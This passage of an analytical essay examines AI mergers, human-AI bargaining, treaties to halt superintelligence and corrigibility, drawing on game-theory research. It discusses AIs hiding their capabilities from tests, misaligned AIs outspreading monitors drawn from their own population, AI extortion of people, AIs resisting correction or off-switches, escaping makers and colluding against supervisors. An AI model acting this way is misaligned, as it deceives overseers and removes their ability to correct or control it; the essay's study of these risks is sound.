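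If someone reports a secret site, a majority of the agency's council can order an inspection, and the country has to open the site within 24 hours. Countries that break the rules face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres. A country may leave with a year's notice, but it has to give up its larger groups of chips when it leaves.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explained the reasoning behind a very similar plan from MIRI. They conceded that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and proposed to build up to it in stages. They also warned that better algorithms could undermine it. These have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If this continued, a limit of 16 chips would have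 to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and inspectors can't watch every computer. The plan therefore also bans some AI research, which Scher and colleagues regretted but thought necessary.

A treaty like this could still help people shape a later merger. It would keep them in charge for longer, which would give them more time to negotiate. If governments added a rule against training a joint successor without permission, the treaty's inspectors could enforce that too.

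Inspectors would find it much harder to notice a merger like the one inside DeepCent, where the two AIs ran side by side, than one that involved training a new model. The plan allows people to keep running existing models, and its inspectors mainly check that nobody is training new ones. Two AIs making a deal could look like ordinary permitted use. The treaty's protection against such deals is that no AI capable of making them should exist.

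The treaty binds governments, and companies through them, but not AIs. Enforcement depends on the inspectors' access and the other countries' willingness to use force. If a secret project still produces an AI stronger than the countries that signed, nothing in the treaty would restrain that AI.

Scher and colleagues intended the halt to be temporary. They suggested several conditions for ending it, including an alignment research field with years of success and a globally monitored project that proceeds carefully. That project might well combine the efforts of several countries. In that case the treaty would postpone a merger arranged by people, and somebody would still have to negotiate the merger's terms.

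### Who could change the terms later

Terms that last also preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote them and continue to exclude everyone who wasn't there. The draft treaty has this problem on a small scale. Five of the fifteen seats on its council belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, a group that dates from 1945, and the other ten rotate. Changing the voting rules takes an amendment, which any country can block, so each of the five could keep its seat forever. The technical rules are much easier to change. In an emergency, the head of the agency can lower the limit on training immediately, and a majority of the council can make the change last.

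Including more countries would make errors in the agreement slower to correct. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve each change.

They considered a related objection, that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They replied that letting the race continue would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That is a fair argument for having a treaty, but it doesn't show that these states should keep their seats permanently.

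Mistakes in the terms matter more when the terms become an AI system's permanent goals. Owners who write their wishes into a shared system today may later find that they misunderstood what they wanted, or that they should have included people who had no part in the deal. If a treaty collapses, everyone can try again, but they may not get that chance once a superintelligent system is faithfully pursuing the wrong goals.

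People who favour early terms can reply that the terms may include rules for revising them. Intelsat's members promised to renegotiate and did. The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years. Alexander and Simon would suspend a dangerous AI instead of deleting it, so people could reverse a wrong decision. Revision rules can also keep the first agreement short, because its drafters don't need to foresee everything.

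But someone has to be in charge of the revisions. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), economists have long known that when a contract can't cover every case, someone needs the authority to decide the rest. Joint profit is highest when that authority goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most. That would usually be people now, but increasingly AIs as they do more of the work. People who wanted to keep that authority would then have to accept a lower joint profit.

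Letting people vote to change the terms is also dangerous, because an AI that is good enough at persuasion can get them to vote away their own protection. A partial answer would be to let later generations raise the minimum share that goes to every person, or include somebody new, but not lower the share or exclude anyone. This would still entrench something that might turn out to be a mistake, but that seems a much smaller risk than entrenching a list of the people and countries who get to decide.

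## Whether human leverage lasts long enough to secure a deal

A guaranteed minimum share for every person is worth little unless the AIs have some reason to accept it. They have one now, because they run on chips that people make, in buildings where people control the power supply. People who want to merge early, or at least settle the terms early, expect this leverage to run out. The retired humans Hanson describes would have to live without it and hope that the law continued to protect them.

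An AI that expects to be much stronger next year may readily promise good terms today, but people may be right not to believe it. Political scientists know this problem well from studying war.

### Why a rising power can't promise much

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared, since some peaceful split should always be better for both. He found two main reasons why they might fail to agree on one. Each side may know more about its own strength than the other does and have reasons to bluff. Or both may know everything they need to, but one can't trust the other to keep the deal.

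The problem of trust is worst when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units of resources a year, and both care about later years almost as much as this one. A war would settle the division permanently and destroy a fifth of the resources in every year to come. The AI would have a 20% chance of winning a war fought this year and a 90% chance of winning one fought in any later year.

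| What happens | People can expect each year | The AI can expect each year |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0.2 × 80 = 16 |
| Peace this year, new terms next year | 28 at most | 72 at least |
| A permanent split of 74 to 26 | 74 | 26 |

Both sides would prefer the permanent split to a war this year. But next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 26. People can foresee this, so they do better by attacking now. The AI's inability to commit to the split is enough to cause this, even if the AI isn't greedy or dishonest.

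Fearon stressed that the declining side may attack because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. On his reading, the United States fought over Kuwait because controlling so much oil would have given Iraq a lot of bargaining leverage, not because it expected Iraq to invade America. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew it would have little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thought this made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

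Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that talks break down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, peace saves 20 units a year, while the AI's expected payoff from war rises by 56, from 16 to 72. If its chance of winning rose only to 40%, that payoff would rise by 16, and people could keep 68 units in peace, more than the 64 they would expect from fighting. So the speed of AI progress matters as well as how far it goes, and a few months of very rapid progress would be the most dangerous case.

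An AI could also be the first to act. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 force a crisis because they expect Elara-3 to outgrow them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to countries, which might attack a rival before that rival builds superintelligence.

These models also suggest that a rising AI should keep the peace, since it gains by waiting. That would reassure people who want a few more years to negotiate. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, which the models of Fearon and Powell don't predict.

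### How much an AI would pay for human help

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a November 2026 preprint by Aydin Mohseni, works out when people have enough leverage to end up at least as well off as they were before AI. Its model covers bargains between people and AI but not mergers, so any conclusion about mergers is an inference.

In the model, people get a share x of all resources and the AI gets the rest. People's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s by making people more productive. If s rises to 5, people reach the same welfare with a fifth of the resources, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. The share that keeps people as well off as before AI is called x_h, so in this example x_h = 0.2.

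Two other numbers describe human leverage:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. At 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
- γ (gamma) is the cost that people can impose on the AI if talks fail, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources and full productivity.

Suppose the AI cares only about its own output and θ is 0.7. Working alone with all the resources, it would produce 70 units. With human help it could produce 100 from the same resources, so it gains from cooperating as long as it gives people less than 30% of the resources. People need 20% to stay as well off as before, so a deal is possible. If θ rises to 0.9, the AI will give up less than 10%, and trade can no longer keep people that well off.

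An AI ten times as capable would produce 700 units alone and 1,000 with people, and would still give up less than 30%. Mohseni's argument therefore depends on how much the AI needs people. Capability matters mainly because a more capable AI will probably need them less.

Threats add to what people can get. As long as γ is no larger than θ, an AI that doesn't care about people will accept the share they need only if

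x_h < 1 − θ + γ

| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Limit on the share the AI will give up | Can people get the 20% they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 30% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 25% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 15% | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | Yes |

Once the AI is fully independent, people need γ to be above 0.2. Mohseni wouldn't call such a relationship mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist. It makes concessions to them only to avoid the damage they could do, and it would presumably look for a way to stop.

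Since γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce, a fixed threat weakens as the AI grows. Sabotage that destroys 20 units of output would cut the output of an AI that makes 80 units by a quarter, but that of an AI that makes 1,000 units by only 2%. A kill switch for half of the world's data centres would instead cut the AI's output by about half at any size, until the AI found computers elsewhere or disabled the switch. People who want lasting leverage should probably prefer threats whose damage grows with the AI's output.

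### What people would actually get

Even if a deal that people would like is possible, they may not get it. The outcome depends on which side bargains better, and Mohseni lets the AI's bargaining power vary to reflect advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only what they would have if talks failed or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is more.

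Suppose failed talks would leave people with half the welfare they had before AI. With s at 5, the AI could match that by giving them less than 8% of the resources. If that was enough to keep them working, they would be half as well off as before, even though the agreement was peaceful and the AI couldn't produce anything without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, people and an uncaring AI could both have done better together than apart, but the bargain achieved this in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

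If two AIs bid for human help and people can work with only one, the competition raises the human share to its maximum of 1 − θ, or 30% when θ is 0.7. The share falls to zero once neither AI needs people.

AIs that still need human help have a reason to merge besides avoiding war, because merging would end the bidding between them and let them pay less for that help. Mohseni noted that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, and a joint successor certainly would. If this is right, people should try to secure their terms before the AIs competing for their help merge, not just before those AIs stop needing it.

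The same worry applies to mergers that people arrange, although the owners of the merged project would then be the single buyer. This concern is similar to Davidson and Hadshar's about monopoly.

### How much an AI would have to care

If θ is 1 and γ is 0, people have no leverage and depend on the AI caring about them. Let α (alpha) be the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to its own goals. Let κ (kappa) be the AI's capability, the output it gets from all the resources at full productivity.

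Leaving people a fifth of the resources reduces the AI's output by 0.2κ and gives people 0.63 of welfare. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if α × 0.63 is more than (1 − α) × 0.2κ, which means α must be more than 0.2κ ÷ (0.2κ + 0.63). An AI with all the bargaining power would have to care about people somewhat more than this to leave them a fifth, because it could choose any smaller share it preferred.

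| Capability (κ) | Least α under any kind of bargaining | Least α if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The exact value of α depends on the units used for output and welfare, so an α of 0.9 doesn't mean that an AI is "90% aligned". The trend toward 1 holds in any units, but it requires that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it compared with what that unit is worth to people. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals.

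This premise may be false, and the earlier example with 1,000 galaxies shows how much it matters. People were easy to satisfy there, and Mohseni's formula again gives a minimum weight of only about 0.11%. So the AI may have to care about people almost as much as possible or hardly at all, depending on how much people need and how badly the AI wants it.

Human needs might also shrink as fast as the AI's abilities grow. If s went from 5 to 50 to 500 while κ went from 1 to 10 to 100, the last column of the table would stay at 0.35. Mohseni accepted this but replied that people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only up to a point. That is probably true on Earth, but it is less clear why an AI with access to the rest of the solar system would want that land so badly.

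The AI also has to keep caring about people. Developers copy, change and retire AI systems, and those that keep more for themselves may spread faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20% of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate 30% of what those AIs have, misaligned AIs lose 15% on average. That is less than the 20% aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned ones spread. Confiscating 60% would raise the average loss to 30% and stop the spread.

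But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, they get worse at catching cheats as more of them become cheats. In this example, the misaligned AIs would take over if they ever made up more than a third of the population. Mohseni therefore wanted monitors from outside that population.

This could be an argument for a merger, since a single successor has no rivals that could outgrow it. But the terms would have to be good. If an AI with an α of 0.98 merged on equal terms with one that didn't care about people at all, and both measured output on the same scale, the successor's α would be 0.49, which is enough in the first row of the table but far too little in the last.

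### Stopping a transition that could benefit everyone

People don't have to let AI become independent. Mohseni added a second period to the model to find out when they would stop it.

Suppose people and a fairly capable AI currently get 60 points each. If people let the AI develop further, the total will rise to 1,000 points, and the AI could give people 100 and keep 900. But by then it will no longer need them, and nothing will force it to give them more than 30. People foresee this and halt development. As a result, they miss out on 40 extra points, and the AI misses out on 840.

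If the AI could bind itself now to give people 100 points later, or even 61, they would let it continue. Timing matters because the two sides also have to negotiate how much the AI promises. While people can still halt the transition, the AI has to offer them more than 60. Once it is independent, it has no reason to offer more than 30, even if the promise could be perfectly enforced. This is probably the best argument for settling terms early, and it applies even if a later deal would be kept.

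Making an AI care moderately about people may not solve the problem. In Mohseni's numerical example, when α (how much the AI cares about people) was 0, people halted the transition in 65% of the later situations, even though it could have benefited both sides. That share rose to 86% when α was 0.8, then fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. The moderately caring AI already treats people very well in the first period, so they have more to lose by letting it grow.

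AIs may be better than states at making credible promises. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, lists the abilities to make credible commitments and to create successor agents among the things machine intelligence could change. A joint successor of the kind Dai described could be such a commitment if its makers gave it a goal that included 100 points for people. But people would have to be able to check that goal, and the commitment would have to keep binding an AI that might eventually outthink whoever enforces it.

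People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI does better by appearing weak. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 points to it, and tests catch 30% of the AIs that hide their abilities. Hiding then gains it 70 points on average, so it will hide unless doing so also loses it at least that many. An aligned AI has the same reason to hide, so catching an AI doing this doesn't show whether it is misaligned. Mohseni concluded that people shouldn't base the decision to halt on capability alone.

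### Other ways for the talks to fail

People could fail to reach a good deal with an AI because they don't know how strong it is. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argued that such failures are especially likely between people and AIs. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of 100 units. People believe they have a 70% chance of winning, and the AI believes its own chance is 60%. People therefore expect 56 units from a war, and the AI expects 48. They would need a total of at least 104 units to both prefer a deal to war, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both.

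Countries can estimate their chances in a war by studying past wars and counting each other's tanks, but people and AIs have no previous wars with each other to learn from, and it is hard to translate a high score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning. The AI may also analyse the evidence differently from people. Goldstein expected people to be overconfident, because many will assume that an AI can never be more than a tool and so will see no reason to bargain with it.

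Some of the things humans and AIs would bargain over are themselves sources of power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in 1939. The Finns could have lived without the islands, but they feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Goldstein saw the same problem with off-switches and with an AI's right to improve itself. Accepting an off-switch weakens an AI in every later negotiation, and letting an AI improve itself weakens humans in the same way. Even a concession that does little immediate harm may therefore be hard to make.

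If fighting started, it might also be harder to contain. Enemies often limit a war by observing obvious limits, such as not crossing a river or not using nuclear weapons, which each expects the other to respect. Many of these limits work because both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no cities or civilians that people could agree to spare in return for their own, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

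Goldstein proposed better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and legal or political rights that give AIs a reason to keep the peace. He also suggested giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, to create a border that both sides could respect. Another suggestion was to build AIs with very different designs, which would make it harder for them to act together. A merger arranged by either people or AIs would remove that protection.

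Goldstein limited his argument to AIs about as powerful as people, because much more powerful AIs would have little reason to bargain with us. His analysis therefore covers the years in which people still have leverage, and it gives reasons to think they could waste it. It doesn't estimate how likely a war is, and several of the causes of war he lists would weaken if people learned to measure AI abilities well.

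### Who holds the leverage

So far "people" have acted as one party. In reality, the AI may need some of them badly and others not at all.

Suppose an AI needs electricity that is worth 100 points to it, and either of two identical countries can supply that electricity. Each country had 30 points before AI and would have 20 if the AI bought from the other. If one asks for 50 points, the other can ask for 45, and they undercut each other until the price reaches 20. Both end up with less than they had before AI, even though the AI can't do without their electricity. They would do much better if they formed a coalition and set the price together.

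Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, something the AI can't get elsewhere. Mohseni worked out an example in which 5% of the population controls the supply of computing. This elite stays at least as well off as before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. To stay as well off, the other 95% need an α of at least 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. Most of this gap comes from assuming that the majority bargain less well and would suffer more if talks failed. If the majority had the elite's advantages, they wouldn't need any care from the AI at a θ of 0.5.

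Forethought made a similar point about ASML and TSMC. A country with nothing so scarce to sell lacks this leverage, even if it has far more people. If AIs negotiate a merger, they might need the consent of those who control such chokepoints. Everyone else would have to hope that this small group represented them or chose to share. Mohseni compared this to how states that don't need their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

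### Leverage may not disappear

Much of this argument assumes that human leverage falls as AI becomes more capable, and Mohseni acknowledged this assumption. The model shows what happens if the AI becomes more independent and harder to hurt, but it can't show that either will happen.

Mohseni mentioned two ways people might stay useful. New tasks for them could keep appearing as machines take over the old ones. People could also keep a comparative advantage because the supply of AI stays limited, as the economics writer Noah Smith has argued. Smith allowed for an exception if more energy always means more computing, because it might then be profitable to take the energy that people live on.

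Human work must also be valuable enough that the AI would lose more without it than people need to be as well off as before, so 1 − θ has to be greater than x_h. American horses still had some value after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, but far fewer people were willing to pay for their feed, and most of the country's horses and mules disappeared.

People also have some influence over θ. Somebody has to build the robots that could run a chip factory, and a government could require human staff at essential points in the supply chain. This would cost money, and a country that did it alone might fall behind its rivals. A project that had already absorbed its rivals could afford it more easily. This is a reason to merge early, and supporters of an early merger could emphasize it more.

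### Would an AI that needs nobody leave people alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposed giving AIs rights such as property ownership, much as Salib and Goldstein did. In the discussion below the post, he argued that people may be safer after they lose their influence than Mohseni's model suggests. He reasoned that as people become weaker, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to. Few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, but more might if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments and had policies that other people hated.

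One reply is that people kill many wild animals without any hostility towards them, by clearing forests and building roads. Barnett recognised that AIs could endanger people in the same way but doubted that they would.

A critic in the same discussion worried more about bargains with AIs than about wars. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic if people gave it enough money. Both sides would prefer that deal to a pandemic, but it would be extortion, and another AI could make the same offer five minutes later. As people became weaker, the terms would get worse. Eventually the AIs might offer people a painless death if they didn't resist, and even this could be better for both sides than a war.

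Barnett replied that such scenarios could happen but wouldn't leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. He expected people to be able to retire comfortably, but admitted that he hadn't fully defended this view. It needs a defence because people might get none of the gains, even in a richer world.

Mohseni conceded part of Barnett's argument. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything that people have, failed talks leave people no worse off. But an AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials will leave them with less, even if it doesn't mean to hurt them. An AI with modest goals would have little reason to outbid them. Much therefore depends on whether AIs want the same things that people need, which nobody can know before seeing the AIs' goals.

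But even an AI with modest goals might not let people correct it. Suppose people value this control as much as everything they consume. Mohseni found that an AI otherwise achieving its goal completely would need an α of at least 0.17 to accept full human control if there were a 10% chance that people would use it to change the AI, and at least 0.64 if the chance were 90%. So the better human oversight works, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Waiting may be less risky for people who want only a comfortable retirement than for people who also want a say.

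### Measuring how much AI still needs people

Better measurements could settle part of this. If θ is low and rising slowly, people have time to negotiate and could reasonably put off some decisions. If it is about to jump, the case for agreeing terms early is much stronger. Mohseni recommended tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still depends on people, as well as how capable AI is, but gave no figures for any of the three inputs.

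Claude led 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic in September 2026. That figure is a starting point for measuring the leverage people have through their labour, but it doesn't show how much of the work would continue without them. METR's estimate of how much faster the company's models are improving doesn't show this either.

Neither figure is an estimate of θ, which would have to cover the whole chain from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres. If a single essential step still needs people, an AI may do 99% of the work and still produce nothing once those people stop working. θ would then be close to zero, but it could rise to nearly 1 within a few months when robots take over that last step, even if the share of tasks that AI can do had risen smoothly for years. Powell's work suggests that bargaining is most likely to fail when a shift is this sudden.

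It would be more useful to estimate what would happen if people stopped working. For power, that means estimating how long a large data centre could run without its operators, its repair crews or the people who supply its power station. For chips, it means estimating how many usable ones a factory would still make after its engineers left, and whether machines could replace worn parts. The importance of TSMC and ASML shows where the chokepoints are, but not how much of the work inside those companies still needs a person. Repeating these estimates every year, and counting the countries or companies able to supply each essential input, would show how fast human leverage is shrinking and who still has it.

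## Whether an AI that obeys people can join a merger and speak for them

As human leverage shrinks, people will depend more on having an AI that bargains for them, as Elara-3 does for the United States. They would presumably want that AI to be corrigible, so that they can shut it down or change it if it stops serving them. But in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI seems unable to merge with one that people can't change, or even with one that they can change in a different way.

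The solar and forest example shows why. AI 1 wants solar panels, AI 2 wants forest, and merging gives each of them 80 points. Suppose AI 1's owners also want solar panels and can rewrite the joint successor. Once AI 2 has handed over its land and machines, the owners can tell the successor to cover everything in panels. They get 100 points instead of 80, and AI 2 gets nothing. AI 2 could have expected 30 points from a war, so it would merge only if it thought the chance of a rewrite was below 62.5%. The owners gain 20 points by rewriting the successor, so AI 2 has little reason to expect them to hold back.

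AI 1 can't solve this by leaving its owners' access out of the successor. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a corrigible AI must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and may only create successors that are also corrigible. Without the condition on successors, an AI could get around its shutdown button by building a replacement without one. A joint successor is also a replacement, so a corrigible AI may not build the one its partner wants.

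People may therefore have to choose between controlling their AI and having it in the merger. If they keep control, the other AIs may merge without theirs. Three equally strong AIs, for example, could become a bloc of two against one. If they give up control, their AI can join, but they can't veto anything the successor does. Dai concluded that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. But he wrote only that a merger would "seemingly" be impossible, and he wasn't sure whether others agreed.

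### Kinds of control a partner might accept

Dai's argument is most convincing when people can rewrite the successor whenever they like. Weaker forms of control would worry a partner less.

People could keep an off-switch but give up the power to rewrite the successor. In the example, the owners would lose their 80 points if they shut it down, so they would do so only if something had gone badly wrong, or by mistake. If AI 2 puts the chance of a shutdown at 10%, it still expects 72 points from merging. The owners could use the switch for extortion, but carrying out the threat would hurt them as much as AI 2. AI 2 might worry even less if a stored copy of each original AI got its assets back after a shutdown. However, Dai's kind of merger is attractive partly because none of the original AIs is left to cheat, and keeping stored copies would bring back that danger.

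If AI 2 also answers to people, the two groups could share control. Either group could stop the successor, but only both together could rewrite it, much as Forethought's consortium would need six founders to unlock its model. Neither group could then take the other's share of control. This looks like the best option, but it depends on both AIs still taking orders from people. An AI that has escaped its makers could have a copy of itself take their place in this arrangement, but people would then need its permission to fix anything.

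People could also approve the successor once and then give up control. To do this safely, they would have to understand the successor very well beforehand. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a proof that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is safe after someone has hacked it, although checks that cover a limited period are feasible. People might still be able to check a successor designed to be easy to check. They could also approve it for a fixed period at a time. But if the successor had to stop whenever people didn't renew their approval, they would in effect have an off-switch, and the partner would treat it as one.

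The successor might even choose to consult people. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two AIs that can always ask a human for supervision. It covers cases where the AIs want the same thing, where their interests conflict, and where one AI is an adversary. In the adversarial case, whether the defending AI stays corrigible depends on its beliefs about the game and about how rational the human is.

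A calculation with invented numbers shows why those beliefs matter. Suppose the successor is 70% sure that a project suits people, and the project is worth 10 points if it does and −20 if it doesn't. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, and asking somebody who always judges correctly is worth 7. Asking is better as long as the person is right more than about 54% of the time. If the successor is 95% sure, that threshold rises to about 90%. So the better the successor understands people, the less it gains by consulting them. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't need to ask anyone what its goal is, so its part of the merged goal gains nothing from the consultation.

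Finally, people's AI could stay separate and sign a treaty. In the solar example, that was worth as much to each side as merging. The partner would still worry that people might order their AI to break the treaty, but it could respond with the forces it had kept. By keeping their AI corrigible, people would then lose the resources needed to police a border and renegotiate, which could be much less than the whole gain from cooperation. Dai's argument matters most if that loss is large.

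### Merged goals can change again

The partner's worry about people rewriting the successor is one case of a more general problem. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argued that an AI may have good reason to change its goals if other AIs can see the change and will treat it better as a result. They imagined one AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips and another whose only goal is to have more thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks.

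The two then meet a powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. With some invented quantities, their options might be:

| What the allies do | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight the third AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adopt its goal | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The allies' shared goal implies that they should give in. The AI that first wanted paperclips ends up working to rid the universe of them, even though it agreed to both changes and each made sense at the time.

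Miller and colleagues suggested that the paperclip AI should have merged only on the condition that it would never again change its goals in a way that made it worse off, judged by its original goal. That would rule out the surrender, because fighting leaves 20 paperclips and surrendering leaves none. If the AI attached the same condition to every later change, it would accept only changes that all its past goals favoured.

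The thumbtack AI might want something in return for agreeing to the condition, because surrender serves its original goal better, bringing 100 thumbtacks instead of 20. It would also need protection, since a partner that can easily stop valuing thumbtacks is an unreliable ally.

If the goal is human welfare instead of paperclips, a merger that starts out good for people could become terrible for them after the next merger. Guaranteeing human welfare a weight in the successor's goals isn't enough, because the successor might trade it away for a gain on its other goals. People would need a rule against later changes that leave them worse off. But that rule would also protect any mistake in the original terms, unless those terms gave people a way to correct it.

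Miller and colleagues also expected AIs to suspect each other of faking a change of goals. An AI might hide a program that later restores its old goals, so its partners would look for one, and so would the AI itself once its goals had really changed. The people who can edit a corrigible AI could also restore its old goals, and its partners would know this. Miller and colleagues argued that if other AIs can visibly make themselves unable to lie, an AI that doesn't do so looks dishonest. A corrigible AI would find it hard to reassure anybody this way, because its owners could undo the change.

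### Do neural networks have goals to combine?

Like Dai's weighted sum, the paperclip story assumes that an AI can identify and edit its own goals. A neural network's goals, if it has any, may be spread across billions of numbers that also determine everything else the network does. Someone would have to separate the goals from the rest of the network before averaging them.

When a critic raised this, Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write their goals down. They could isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals and have the successor maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would probably still have to look inside the networks to set the weights, because the outputs of two networks don't share a common scale. Dai expected any AIs whose goals couldn't be isolated to lose out to nearly as intelligent AIs whose goals could be, because the second group could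 merge and coordinate better.

That prediction holds only if there are enough separable AIs to merge with. Suppose that making an AI's goals separable reduces its output by 5%, and that merging adds 20%, but only if it meets another separable AI. If one rival in ten is separable, the expected gain from merging is 2%, which is less than the 5% loss. The gain exceeds the loss only when more than a quarter of rivals are separable, so the first separable AIs could lose to their rivals before there were others to merge with.

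Today companies decide which systems get chips, and they have strong reasons to prefer systems they can correct. While that lasts, being corrigible is a competitive advantage, even if it rules out some mergers. Dai's prediction is more plausible after the transition from human control, when AIs that people can shut down would compete with AIs that nobody can. Before then, separable goals might even help people, because a technique that lets one AI find another's goals might let human auditors find them too.

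Current AIs can't merge. Barnett, who proposed giving AIs legal freedom, expects their ability to coordinate to improve step by step and to differ between systems. Power would then concentrate gradually in fewer AI agents, so people could notice the harm and pull back before it became extreme. He also expects people to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do, so people wouldn't face flawless coordination while still in charge.

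One reply is that gradual improvement can still end with AIs acting as a single agent. Barnett's argument doesn't rule that out, but it suggests that people will get some warning if they watch the right things and the steps aren't too large.

### Programs that read each other's code

An AI that can't merge might still cooperate if it could prove to others how it will behave. Game theorists study this with programs that read each other's code before they choose. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects, so no opponent can exploit it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can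 search for long enough proofs, even though each needs proof about the other.

If a corrigible AI's move depends on an instruction that somebody might give later, DupocBot can't prove from the AI's code alone that the AI will cooperate, so DupocBot would defect. This is a very simple version of Dai's problem.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about each other, such as an AI that can question a rival but can't see inside it. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more transparency made more cooperation possible and made cooperation more likely to win out. A partner that works with probabilities instead of proofs might accept a corrigible AI if it thought people were unlikely to interfere. But Duclaux and colleagues were mainly worried about AIs colluding against the people who supervise them, and concluded that it matters how much AIs can learn about each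 other. The transparency that would help an AI that obeys people find partners could also help other AIs collude.

Experiments with language models give less clear-cut results than the theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when scrambled names hid the code's purpose.

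They then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten runs, the agents wrote new programs ten times and could read their opponent's previous program. Some agents tried only to maximise their own score, some also had instructions not to deceive or exploit anyone, and others could deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the more successful types spread. In a game about collecting coins, the purely self-interested agents took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could last.

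So reading code allowed cooperation but didn't guarantee it. After the first round, the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds, and their programs made less use of the opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament, analysing code was so unreliable that the best-placed programs ignored their opponents' code. All these programs were far easier to read than a neural network. Being right 88% of the time is a poor basis for handing over everything you own to a successor, though it may be good enough for a game.

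People's AI may do better with a contract than a merger. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once. It compared four remedies: repeating the game, giving players reputations, letting a third party decide for them, and letting them sign contracts to pay each other depending on what happens. Contracts and third parties worked best. Repetition worked much less well when agents kept changing partners. A corrigible AI can sign a contract and still let people switch it off. But the contracts in such experiments hold only because the experimenters enforce them.

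### Agents that coordinated without permission

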